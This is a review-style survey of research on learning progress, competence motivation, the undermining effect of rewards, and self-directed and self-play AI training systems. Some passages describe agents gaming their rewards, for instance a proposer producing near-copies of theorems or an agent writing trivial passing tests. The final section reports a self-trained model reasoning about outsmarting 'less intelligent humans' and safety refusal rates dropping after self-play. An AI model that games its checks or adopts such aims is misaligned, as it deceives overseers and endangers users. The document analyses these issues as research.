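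Seeking learning progress appears to have helped the people who did it a lot. Ten and colleagues identified one subgroup whose choices followed learning progress and hardly depended on percent correct, and another whose choices followed errors and hardly depended on progress. After about 80 free turns, the error-driven players drifted towards the random family, while the progress-driven players did not. By the end, 64% of the progress-driven players had mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the error-driven players.

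Following progress may have made them better learners, but the two measures partly reflect the same event. Anyone who sticks with the hard family long enough to master it, whether from stubbornness or a lucky early guess, will have a rising score on the activity she keeps choosing. Her choices will then look like a preference for progress in the model, even if progress wasn't why she stayed.

### Hide-and-seek with adults and four-year-olds

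In an earlier study, Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb offered adults 64 games and asked how much they had improved at each, but the answers did not predict which games they went on to play. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) suspected that people are poor at reporting their own progress, so they tried to infer it from people's behavior.

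In the study, 55 students played hide-and-seek online with three cartoon characters. A character disappeared behind a long hedge, the player clicked where it might come out, and it reappeared. One character's hiding places were scattered widely around a spot that rarely moved. Another hid close to its spot, but the spot often moved. The third was in between. Nobody explained the patterns or rewarded correct guesses, and players could switch characters whenever they wanted.

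Here learning progress meant the drop in error from one turn to the next:

progress = previous error − latest error

expected progress = latest error − expected next error

A computer model of the learner supplied the errors and kept a running estimate of the error to expect next. Players tended to stay with a character while they were making progress, and an increase of one standard deviation in progress cut the odds of switching by about 12%. When they did switch, an increase of one standard deviation in a character's expected progress raised the odds of choosing it by 27%, while the same increase in novelty more than doubled them. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on. Players' errors fell for the two less noisy characters but not for the noisiest one, which they also liked least.

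"Expected progress" is highest for the character whose latest miss most exceeds the player's usual miss. For example, if a player usually misses a character by 4 centimetres but has just missed it by 10, and the model moves its estimate 30% of the way towards the latest error, the predicted next miss is 5.8 centimetres and expected progress is 4.2 centimetres. A player who goes back to that character could be trying to learn, but could also want to make up for an embarrassing miss.

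*Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) used a touchscreen version of the game and analysed data from 87 Dutch children who were just turning four. On average, the children played 28 turns in about four minutes. When they switched characters, both novelty and expected progress predicted which one they chose. In the model, the odds of choosing a character rose by 34% per unit of novelty and 42% per unit of expected progress. The size of the expected error made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that children simply go where they make the most mistakes.

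The evidence on progress is thin, however. The 95% confidence interval for the 42% figure runs from 2% to 99%, and the researchers had not preregistered the analysis. As a group, the children did not reliably get better at finding the characters, so it is odd that learning progress would guide them. One explanation is that some children learned and others didn't. Another is that the difference between two successive errors mostly reflects where the character happened to hide.

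Children whose errors fell over time were less likely to leave a character while they were making progress, as the theory predicts. For children whose errors did not fall, the fitted coefficient has the opposite sign, meaning that they were more likely to leave as their progress increased. These children also tended to stay with familiar characters. (The paper describes the result for progress in both directions, but its discussion agrees with the coefficient.) Poli and colleagues note that children may learn less because they stick to what they know, or may stick to what they know because they find the game hard. The researchers also suggest that some children were trying to improve while others were enjoying the surprises.

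### Progress before the first success

*Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "latent learning progress" for progress that a learner can work out from what she knows about the problem and what she has already tried. For example, someone trying a lock's 1,000 combinations one after another has a success rate of zero until it opens, so any formula based on performance shows no progress. Yet after 400 combinations, she is closer to opening the lock than when she started.

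In their experiment, 175 university students played a potion-making game with six recipes to learn. Two each made a simple potion from two ingredients combined in the right order. The other four made two harder potions, each with a long recipe of four raw ingredients and a short recipe of two finished potions. Only one of the harder potions was linked to the simple ones. Its long recipe was one simple recipe followed by the other, and its short recipe combined the two finished simple potions.

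On each of 144 turns, a student chose which recipe to work on, added ingredients and saw the flask either fill or stay empty. The correct order for a recipe never changed, so one success revealed it and one failure ruled out the order tried. A two-item recipe had 12 possible orders and a four-item recipe had 24. But a student who knew both two-item recipes and guessed their link to a four-item recipe had only two orders to try for it.

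Until the first success, the researchers calculated

latent learning progress = 1 − (orders tried / orders possible)

and after it they set the value to zero. Despite the name, the number measures how much is left to try. Nine different failures on a short recipe bring it down to 0.25, while six on a long one leave it at 0.75. The average fitted weight was therefore negative, and so was the weight on past performance. In plain terms, students favoured recipes they had not yet solved, and among those the ones closest to a solution.

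Across the students, the model that combined performance with latent progress had a share of 0.63. A version that added a direct preference for or against linked recipes had 0.22, and the model with performance and ordinary learning progress had 0.12. Ordinary progress stays at zero until the first success, so the game was a hard test for it. Molinaro and colleagues chose the game partly because this separates the two signals. The result therefore shows that people can follow progress that doesn't yet appear in their scores, but not that latent progress beats ordinary progress in general.

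Many students picked one recipe and kept at it until they had solved it, sometimes testing the orders systematically. Habit would produce much the same behavior, so the researchers added a tendency to repeat the last choice to their models. This improved the fit but did not change which model did best.

Among human experiments on learning progress, this game comes closest to involving subgoals, because an easy goal can unlock a harder one. Students benefited from the link. Those who solved both long recipes took about 17 attempts on the linked one and about 22 on the other. The gap was smaller for the short recipes, at about 12 attempts against 13. But these results don't show that students learned the simple potions in order to make the harder one. They may have started there because two ingredients are easier than four. Molinaro and colleagues conclude that the links mainly affected how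 fast students learned, and affected their choices mostly through that. A sharper test would be to tell some players about the link in advance and see whether they turned to the simple potions sooner.

Students also differed a great deal, and the researchers sorted them into four clusters. The largest, with 75 students, learned nearly everything and made good use of the links. Another 53 struggled with the long recipes but kept choosing them, and 39 switched often and learned little. The remaining eight kept making the few potions they had already mastered. They succeeded on 67% of turns when they could choose, and on 46% when they had to attempt everything in the final test. Latent progress helped to explain the choices of all four clusters, though the strongest learners relied on it most. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports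 that language models choose differently from people on this kind of task.

### How strong the case is

All three teams fitted models to choices that people had made freely. None changed how much progress people were making while keeping everything else the same, for instance by giving half the players feedback that exaggerated their improvement, so it is hard to rule out other motives that rise and fall with progress. *The neuroscientific basis of flow* reports a different kind of evidence that people follow learning progress. People felt more absorbed in a task, and were harder to distract, when they were making more learning progress. It is also unclear which causes which here, since someone absorbed in a task is likely to learn faster.

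One rival motive is the wish to finish things. In *Making Progress on the Effort Paradox*, Devine and Otto (2021) had people sort digits by rules that switched either rarely or often. Frequent switching is tiring. Some versions of the task showed a green bar that filled as people completed trials, whether or not they were improving. In the second experiment, when two versions were equally difficult, the 67 participants preferred the one with the bar. They usually avoided the harder version, but not when it was the only one with a bar.

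That finding could also explain behaviour attributed to latent learning progress. A student who has ruled out nine of twelve possible orders has, in effect, a progress bar that is three-quarters full. She may keep going because she is learning or because she is nearly done, and the potion game does not separate these explanations. The objection applies less to ordinary learning progress, because players of the monster game had 250 turns whichever family they chose. Sayalı, Heling and Cools's work on sums also concerns improvement itself rather than closeness to finishing. The Dutch university medical centre Radboudumc (2023) interprets it as suggesting that hard tasks stop feeling unpleasant when people have room to progress.

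People differ widely in how much they follow learning progress. The weights on learning progress in the monster game ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, and the four-year-olds split according to how well they were learning. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* warns that averaging over a group can mix up the mechanisms behind exploration. On present evidence, many people take some account of learning progress, alongside novelty and difficulty, and those who weight it heavily tend to learn more. But people vary too much to state as a general law that they follow it.

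The studies also offered few options: four families, three characters and six recipes. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) criticizes the field in general for this, citing the monster game as one example. A player with four options can try them all and keep a rough tally for each, but with thousands, most would have no record from which to estimate progress, and the player would have to guess from similar activities.

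The participants in these experiments also did not have to invent a goal. *The Curious U* identifies the same gap in the theory, which assumes a known and fixed set of tasks. Discovering a new task can even look like a step backwards, because the learner starts out incompetent at it and her average competence drops. A child who creates a new task by inventing a game can use her learning progress to judge whether the game is worth another hour, but only after she has thought of it and played it for a while.

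## Competence and the effect of outside rewards

A pianist may still enjoy a piece she learned twenty years ago, long after her learning progress on it has fallen to zero. Psychologists often explain such pleasures by a need for competence, meaning a wish to feel effective. This idea is older and less precisely defined than learning progress, and it comes with a warning that outside rewards can make people less keen on things they used to do for fun.

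### A need to be effective

In 1918, the psychologist Robert Woodworth wrote about the "pleasure of being a cause", which Ryan and colleagues see as a forerunner of White's effectance motivation. Part of White's evidence, as Lepper and Henderlong (2000) describe it, was how much time and effort young children put into learning to walk and talk with little instruction or outside reward. For example, toddlers who can already crawl well keep trying to walk even though they often fall.

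Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people have three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy (the sense of acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (connection with other people). Deci and Ryan (2000) argue that these needs are necessary to fully explain which goals people pursue and why. A girl learning the violin may satisfy all three if she plays the tune correctly, chose the instrument herself and plays with friends.

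The needs also interact. According to cognitive evaluation theory, an older part of the framework, feeling more competent makes people more intrinsically motivated only if they also feel that they are acting by choice. If the girl's parents force her to practise, playing well may do little to increase her interest in the violin.

### Four meanings of competence

An analysis of texts on self-determination theory found four meanings of the need for competence, though the theorists write about it as a single need. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) builds on that analysis and matches each meaning to reward formulas that AI researchers had already written.

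**Effectance** is noticing that your action caused something, whether or not you intended it. A program called RIDE computes

reward = ‖φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)‖ / √*N*(*s*′)

where φ is a learned description of the situation, trained to ignore what the agent can't affect, and *N*(*s*′) is the same visit count as in the novelty bonus, so switching on a lamp pays less each time. White's original definition required the effect to be new, but recent texts on self-determination drop that condition. Without the division by √*N*, an agent could happily flick the switch for ever.

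**Skill use** is noticing a chance to use a skill, or noticing that you are using one. In a system called DIAYN, a second network predicts which skill *g* the agent is using from the resulting state *s*′. The reward is log *q*(*g* | *s*′), where *q* is the probability the network assigns to the correct skill. The maximum reward is 0, when that probability is 1. If there are four skills and the network assigns them equal probability, the reward is log₂ ¼ = −2 bits. Agents trained this way learned to run, hop and flip without any outside task.

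**Task performance** means doing well at something you meant to do. The system RIG draws a goal for the agent from a learned range of situations and gives it a reward equal to the negative of its distance from that goal. A stricter version of the psychological definition also requires the task to demand some skill. Distance alone doesn't capture this requirement, so Lintunen and colleagues turn to methods that pick goals of suitable difficulty.

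**Capacity growth** means getting better at a skill or gaining new ones. Learning progress covers getting better at a skill. For gaining new ones, Lintunen and colleagues point to a 2004 system that adds a skill whenever a notable event occurs, such as a bell ringing, and then learns to make it happen again. The reward is 1 − *P*, where *P* is roughly how strongly the agent expected its skill to bring about the event at that moment, so the reward shrinks towards zero as the skill becomes reliable. The designers listed the notable events by hand.

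Lintunen and colleagues match the formulas to the meanings by argument and have not tested whether people's sense of competence follows any of those formulas. But writing them down does reveal confusion about the meanings, since learning progress fits parts of three of them and it is unclear how effectance relates to the others.

### The expert, the beginner and the lucky winner

Suppose three people each throw ten darts at a bullseye on Monday and ten more on Friday. The expert hits it nine times each day. The beginner never hits it, but her average miss shrinks from 30 centimetres to 15. The third player throws wildly, with an average miss of 30 centimetres on both days, but hits the bullseye twice on Friday by luck.

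| | Expert | Beginner | Lucky player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on Friday | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Change in hit rate | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Reduction in average miss | 0 cm | 15 cm | 0 cm |

If growth is measured by the change in hit rate, only the person who learned nothing counts as growing, but if the distance is measured instead, the beginner does. So the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice among the four meanings.

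Luck also does little to raise a skill-use signal. Suppose the players may aim at any of four targets. If an observer who sees where the expert's dart landed gives her true target a probability of 0.9, the expert earns log₂ 0.9, or about −0.15 bits. The wild thrower's darts don't reveal what she was aiming at, so the observer gives each target a probability of 0.25 and she earns −2 bits, even when a dart hits. Effectance ranks the players differently and may well favour the wild thrower, whose darts keep landing in new places.

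Growth signals, which reward improvement, give an expert darts player no reason to play once she has stopped improving. If she still enjoys darts, either people value using a skill as well as improving it, or she enjoys something else about playing, such as beating her friends.

An artificial agent that chose its own goals by these signals would behave very differently depending on the version:

- With effectance, it would look for large changes it had seldom caused before, so tipping over a bookcase would score well.
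- With skill use, it would keep performing skills that have clearly different results, including ones it mastered long ago.
- With task performance, it would pick goals it was sure to reach. The ideal goal is to stay exactly where it is, since the distance is then zero. RIG escapes this because it draws its goals from a distribution and doesn't choose the ones that pay best.
- With growth, it would practise whatever was improving and drop it once it stopped improving.

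An agent repairing a program could fall into the task-performance trap by writing a series of trivial tests that all pass. Similarly, the eight students in the potion game kept making potions they had already mastered. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) count only improvement as competence-based motivation, so their definition excludes this behavior. But improvement doesn't guarantee a useful skill. They warn that a robot following its own interests might search someone's bag or break fragile objects while learning to handle them.

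### Paying people for what they already enjoy

According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, learning theorists had firmly established by 1970 that rewards strengthen behaviour. Deci wondered whether this held for activities people already liked. In a 1971 experiment, he offered some students a dollar for each of four puzzles they completed in time. After the payments stopped, the paid students put less effort into the puzzles than the unpaid students did.

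Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied the effect of rewards on nursery-school children in 1973. They chose the half or so who had shown most interest in a new drawing activity. They promised some of these children a "good player" award for drawing, gave others the award unexpectedly, and gave the rest nothing. Later, when no award was on offer, the children who had been promised one showed less interest in drawing than those who had received nothing, but the unexpected award did not reduce children's interest.

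Psychologists call this the undermining effect. The surprise group is the most informative part of the experiment because it shows that receiving a prize was not enough to reduce children's interest in drawing. One explanation is that a child who draws for a promised award comes to see the award as her reason for drawing. Cognitive evaluation theory explains the effect in terms of psychological needs. A reward can raise people's interest by informing them that they are competent, or lower it by making them feel controlled. The theory therefore predicts different effects for different rewards.

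Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, summarise their analysis of 128 experiments on how outside rewards affect intrinsic motivation. They measured effects by Cohen's *d*, which is the rewarded group's average minus the unrewarded group's, divided by the standard deviation within groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.40 puts the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?*, repeated the analysis with 142 published experiments.

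"Behaviour" here is mostly what people did in a free period after the rewards had ended, and an asterisk marks effects that the analysis could not distinguish from zero:

| Type of reward | Behaviour (Deci and colleagues) | Behaviour (Lehtivuori) | Stated interest (Deci and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Unexpected prize | +0.01* | −0.04* | +0.05* |
| Prize not tied to the task | −0.14* | +0.10* | +0.21* |
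| Prize for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 |
| Prize for finishing it | −0.44 | −0.48 | −0.17 |
| Prize for doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.01* |

The first two columns match closely, which is reassuring, but the analyses are not independent because Lehtivuori followed the earlier method and searched much of the same literature. Self-reported interest also changes much less than behavior.

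Praise can also lower motivation if it pressures people. In five studies that varied how the experimenter delivered praise, praise that simply informed people raised their motivation (*d* = 0.66), while praise that pressured them lowered it (*d* = −0.44). This is good evidence for the theory, although it comes from only a few studies.

### What the two sides make of it

Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 1994 meta-analysis, which found that rewards did no overall harm to intrinsic motivation. They told teachers not to worry about incentive schemes. Critics objected, and Cameron and Pierce replied in 1996 with *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, subtitled "Protests and Accusations Do Not Alter the Results". In *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, Eisenberger and Cameron argued that rewards do harm only under narrow conditions that are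 easy to avoid.

Deci and colleagues replied that Cameron and Pierce had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, used some unsuitable control groups, and sometimes measured "intrinsic" motivation while the reward was still on offer. They also objected that Cameron and Pierce had discarded about 20% of the effects as outliers, compared with about 4% in their own analysis. The objection about dull tasks is fair. Among 11 studies that used both kinds, rewards sharply reduced later work on interesting tasks (*d* = −0.68) but not on dull ones (*d* = 0.18, not statistically significant). But mixing the tasks can't explain the whole dispute, because every harmful effect on behaviour remained when Deci and colleagues added the dull tasks to their own analysis.

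Praise and promised prizes have opposite effects on intrinsic motivation, so an average across all rewards mostly reflects how many studies of each kind it includes. Deci and colleagues reported such an average (*d* = −0.24) but called the exercise, in a sense, meaningless.

Researchers disagree mainly about rewards for doing well. *Effects of reward on intrinsic motivation* (Eisenberger, 1999) argues that the effect depends on what people must do to earn the reward, and that rewards can increase their sense of self-determination. Lehtivuori's figures partly support this view. Rewards for good performance slightly raised people's stated interest (*d* = 0.11), although people later did less of the activity. Deci and colleagues point out that most of these experiments gave everyone the maximum reward, which seldom happens outside a laboratory. In the six studies where some people got less,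 and the comparison group got neither rewards nor feedback, the effect on later behaviour was −0.88, the largest in the analysis. However, the people who got less also learned that they had done badly, so the reward alone can't explain the whole effect.

In *The role of rewards in motivation*, Bardach and Murayama think both camps can be right about different stages of learning. An outside reward can get a reluctant student started. As she learns more, she notices new questions and finds the subject easier to follow, and learning becomes rewarding in itself. A reward introduced at that point may interrupt the process. This would explain why rewards do no harm on dull tasks, but Bardach and Murayama call for more research on how one kind of motivation turns into the other.

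It is safest to conclude only that promising people prizes for an activity they enjoy tends to reduce how much of it they do after the prizes stop. Nearly all the experiments used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing. In workplaces, Lehtivuori found no reliable link between performance pay and intrinsic motivation (*r* = 0.05), and only a weak negative one where employees saw the pay as controlling (*r* = −0.10).

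### Adding intrinsic reward to task reward

Designers of artificial agents often face the reverse problem, in which intrinsic reward draws the agent away from its task. An agent that maximises *r*(task) + β · *r*(intrinsic) trades one reward against the other, and may never finish the task.

Suppose finishing a task pays 10 points and ends the episode, while practising an easy skill pays β points per step. Like most such agents, this one discounts the future, so a point one step from now is worth 0.95 points today. Another round of practice delays the 10 points and therefore costs

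10 − 0.95 × 10 = 0.5 points.

If β is below 0.5, the agent finishes at once. If β is 1, every further round is worth more than the delay costs, so the agent practises for ever and collects

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 points,

twice what it would get for finishing. Patience makes matters worse. With a discount of 0.99, a round of practice costs only 0.1 points, so even a small bonus will keep the agent from its task.

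A reward that fades works better. Suppose practice earns 1 point at first and 10% less each time. With the discount back at 0.95, the agent practises seven times and then finishes, because an eighth round would earn less than the 0.5 it loses by delaying. Learning progress should fade in this way as a skill levels off. But absolute learning progress on coin flips averages about 0.14 however long the agent guesses, and the patient agent loses only 0.1 by delaying. With β at 1, that agent would keep guessing indefinitely instead of finishing.

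Reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide learning, can avoid the trap. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

bonus = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount and Φ, the potential, is a fixed score for each state, set to zero once the task is over. The agent earns points for moving to a better state and loses them when it leaves. Suppose γ is 0.95 and practice raises the potential from 0 to 4. The agent gets 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 points for that step. If it finishes on the next step, it receives 10 − 4 = 6 points, worth 5.7 after discounting. The total is 9.5, the same as it would have earned by practising once and then finishing with no bonus. Finishing immediately still earns 10. If the agent keeps practising instead, it loses 0.2 points on every further step, which eventually cancels the 3.8.

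Most of the signals described so far don't have this form. A visit-count bonus, for instance, adds points when the agent reaches a rare state and never subtracts them. Signed learning progress comes close if the designer treats the agent's competence as part of its state, applies the discount and subtracts the points at the end. Absolute learning progress doesn't, because an agent whose success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then recovers earns 0.8 points for ending up where it began.

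The drawback of shaping is that competence no longer counts for its own sake. The bonus may help the agent find a good plan sooner, but it can't make a detour worthwhile if the task alone doesn't justify it. This suits an agent repairing a program, but it suits a household robot less well because nobody yet knows which skills the robot will need. For such robots, Baldassarre and colleagues describe a different arrangement, in which the robot first explores on its own and then faces tasks that a user might set. Because the phases are separate, the bonus and the task reward are never added into a total that the robot could exploit, although it can still waste the first phase on skills that nobody wants.

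### Where the comparison with people fails

An agent that maximises the sum of intrinsic and task rewards does not show the undermining effect merely because a designer adds a task reward, since the two terms are separate. If the designer later removes the task reward, the intrinsic term has the same value it would have had in the same situation if the task reward had never been added. The agent may still practise less than before, perhaps because it has stopped making learning progress or because its habits are slow to change. Neither cause involves feeling controlled, and the formula has no term for autonomy.

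Surprise rewards affect children and standard reinforcement learners differently. A standard reinforcement learner adjusts its estimates by the gap between the reward it expected and the one it got, so an unexpected reward strengthens the behavior that preceded it more than an expected one does. The children in the drawing experiment lost interest in drawing when they had been promised a prize, but not when the prize was a surprise. Their reaction seems to depend on why they thought they were drawing, and an agent that only adds up rewards has no beliefs about its reasons.

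The comparison has some support, since Bardach and Murayama cite brain studies suggesting that people process money and the pleasure of learning partly in the same network. They also mention a rival explanation of undermining, which is that after a period of prizes, the same activity without them feels like a loss. A designer could reproduce this in a machine by scoring each reward against the recent average. The agent would then lose interest when the prizes stopped, but it would also lose interest after surprise prizes, unlike the children.

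## Agents trained to pick tasks by their own progress

If a designer adds learning progress to an agent's task reward, the agent may keep practising for ever. One way to avoid this is to reward the agent only for achieving its current goal, and use its learning progress to choose which goal it practises next. Researchers have trained robots and language models this way. Some recent language models also write their own tasks, but the signal that guides them mostly measures difficulty rather than progress.

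### The training loop

An autotelic agent repeats six steps:

1. It proposes a goal or draws one from a set.
2. It attempts the goal.
3. A check scores the attempt.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to make success more likely.
5. The agent revises its estimate of how often it achieves the goal, and compares this with an older estimate to find its progress.
6. It chooses the next goal, favouring those with the most progress.

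Suppose an agent in the text world Little-Zoo still succeeds at grasping water 95% of the time, while its success rate has risen from 30% to 60% at growing plants and from 0% to 10% at growing lions. Its progress on the three tasks, measured as the change in success rate, is 0, 0.3 and 0.1. If it picks goals in proportion to progress, it makes three quarters of its attempts on plants and a quarter on lions. When its success with plants levels off, it moves on to lions.

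An agent shows no progress on a goal it has always failed, even if the goal is promising. Designers therefore make the agent pick some goals at random.

The fifth step gets harder as the number of goals grows. According to Gaven and colleagues, some earlier robots divided a simple, continuous range of goals into regions and tracked progress in each. Physical robots learned to use tools this way within a few dozen hours. CURIOUS, a 2019 program by Cédric Colas and colleagues, relied on people to sort the goals into groups. Grouping works badly if some goals in a group are much harder than others, or if practice in one group also helps with another.

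### Predicting progress on 25,000 goals

Little-Zoo has about 20 million combinations of instruction and starting scene. Gaven and colleagues trained their agent, MAGELLAN, on 25,000 of them. About 20,000 were impossible because the scene lacked something the agent needed. Of the rest, about 4,000 involved grasping objects, 800 growing plants, 175 growing herbivores and 25 growing carnivores.

Training lasted 500,000 attempts. An agent choosing goals at random would try each one about 20 times, making 400,000 attempts at impossible goals and only 500 at goals involving carnivores. Twenty attempts are too few to measure a rate of improvement, and testing every goal even once would take another 25,000 attempts.

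MAGELLAN predicts its success instead. The agent is a small language model, Flan-T5, with two sets of add-on weights, one for acting and one for judging its own ability. The second set reads a goal and outputs *C*, the estimated probability of success. Training moves *C* towards the results of recent attempts. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, a success with one plant also raises the estimate for plants it has never tried. The agent keeps old copies of the predictor and calculates

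progress(*g*) = | *C*(now, *g*) − *C*(earlier, *g*) |

It then picks goals in proportion to this number, while the share of random picks falls from 100% to 20% over training.

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, keeping a separate record for each goal, and keeping one record for each group of goals that people had defined. Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without human-made groups to reach 90% success in every category. On goals the agent had never seen, its predicted success rate was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate records and 0.09 for human-made groups. Its predictions were worst for carnivores, off by 0.30.

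The agent with human-made groups learned faster because people had given it a large advantage by putting all the impossible goals into one group. Its random choices were among five groups, so one in five was a carnivore goal, compared with one in a thousand for MAGELLAN. Even at the end of training, about 16% of MAGELLAN's attempts were random picks of impossible goals.

MAGELLAN did better when the researchers replaced all the goals partway through. If the agent was learning about carnivores at the time, its estimates carried over to the new carnivore goals and it kept up with the grouped method. The experiment did not test how well MAGELLAN handles noise, because Little-Zoo is deterministic and contains nothing like the coin flips that can look like progress. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from such a controlled world to real ones.

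### A model that writes its own exercises

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates goals instead of selecting them from a list, as MAGELLAN does. One language model writes programming exercises as the proposer and attempts them as the solver.

Each exercise has a program, an input and an output. For example, if the program doubles a number and the input is 3, the output is 6. In two kinds of exercise, the proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs them to find the output. The solver then has to predict the output, or find an input that would produce it. In the third kind, the solver sees examples of inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Python also rejects exercises that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results when run twice. The only exercise the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input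 unchanged, though the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

The paper describes the proposer as maximising the model's own learning progress. The reward it actually uses depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1

This pays for exercises that are hard but solvable. Here is how it might treat three of them:

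| Exercise | Solve rate now | Proposer's reward | Solve rate after practice | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a digit | 10% | 0.9 | 10% | 0 |
| Trace an unfamiliar loop | 50% | 0.5 | 90% | 0.4 |
| Add a short list | 90% | 0.1 | 95% | 0.05 |

The first program might multiply two enormous numbers and return a digit from the middle of the product. It returns the same digit every time, so it passes the check for randomness, but a solver that can't do the multiplication can only guess. The formula gives the highest reward to this exercise, although the solver learns nothing from it.

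In practice, the solver makes only a limited number of attempts, which helps. With eight attempts, it fails every one 43% of the time on the guessing exercise, and the proposer then gets nothing. For a true solve rate *p*, the average reward is

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸

which comes to 0.47 for the guess, 0.50 for the loop and 0.10 for the list. The proposer still earns almost as much for an exercise that teaches nothing as for the one that teaches the most.

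The system still raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-made exercises. Larger models gained more. A Llama model improved only from 16.0 to 19.2, below the 20.5 reached by a version trained on human-made maths problems.

### What self-play adds

Most of the improvement did not depend on the proposer's reward. When Zhao and colleagues had the model write exercises without training it to write them, a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 in the full system. The score was lower, at 43.8, when they instead removed the past exercises that the proposer was shown and told to differ from. Variety seems to have mattered more than the reward for difficulty.

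*CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with a coding model. Training the proposer raised the score on coding tests slightly, from 55.0 to 56.9. The maths score was 47.7 with proposer training and 48.0 without it. The versions without proposer training were run only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

Later systems kept the basic design. *π-Play* (2026) notes that R-Zero, SSP and Dr. Zero all pair an examiner with a student. Many still reward difficulty in some form. R-Zero gives the highest reward to questions that the student gets right half the time. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) explains that SPICE aims for a set amount of variation in the answers. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave Absolute Zero a reward that peaked at a 50% solve rate, and its accuracy fell by 2%.

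A proposer can also earn reward for something closer to progress. The most direct method is to train a copy of the solver on some new exercises and see whether it improves on a set of reference problems. A system called SOAR does this, but it needs many extra training runs. *CompassPlay* uses a cheaper approximation:

reward = cos(*g*(exercise), *g*(reference))

Each *g* is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the solver's error changes with each of its parameters. The reward is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When they point the same way, a small training step on the exercise should also reduce errors on the reference problems. This reward raised the average scores to 58.4 on coding and 50.4 on maths. The maths result needs repeating because it varied by 2.9 points between runs, about as much as its lead over Absolute Zero's reward.

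The reference problems were 32 maths problems with correct solutions, taken from an existing collection. They determine which improvements count, which is part of what the weights do in the student's study plan. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes the similar point that, for curious and autotelic agents in general, an engineered signal still defines what counts as developing.

A proposer can game even this reward. In a second experiment, the proposer wrote mathematical statements for a solver to prove. It saw a theorem the solver had already proved, and that theorem's proof served as the reference. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible statements were near-copies of the theorem, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

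Self-play may mainly make a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Chae and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The self-trained models did better with few attempts. With many, the original models caught up and moved slightly ahead, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Chae and colleagues argue that self-play can't find solutions that the original model gives no probability. But language models give almost any text some probability, so in practice the solutions it can't find are those too rare to turn up during training. The experiment tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

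In *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, smaller models often stopped improving after a few rounds, while larger ones improved more slowly but for longer. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation for both the improvement and the levelling off. A better model produces more correct answers to learn from, which improves it further, until there is little left to gain.

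### Safety before and after

Zhao and colleagues reported several instances of worrying reasoning by their Llama model. In one, which they called an "uh-oh moment", the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few passages can't show that self-play caused the problem, because the original model might write such things too, but they were a good reason to run proper tests.

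*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four Absolute Zero models before and after self-training. The HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench scores are the percentage of answers to harmful requests that were judged safe. The RedCode-Gen score is the percentage of requests for malicious programs that the model refused.

| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
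|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All fourteen scores fell. Some drops were small, such as the smaller base model's on HarmBench, which amounts to 18 of 400 requests. But SALAD-Bench has about 21,000 requests, so chance is unlikely to explain drops of six to nine points. The most striking change was on RedCode-Gen, where the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one.

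These were base models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Some of their "safe" answers may just have been confused or useless. If so, part of the decline could have happened because the models got better at answering.

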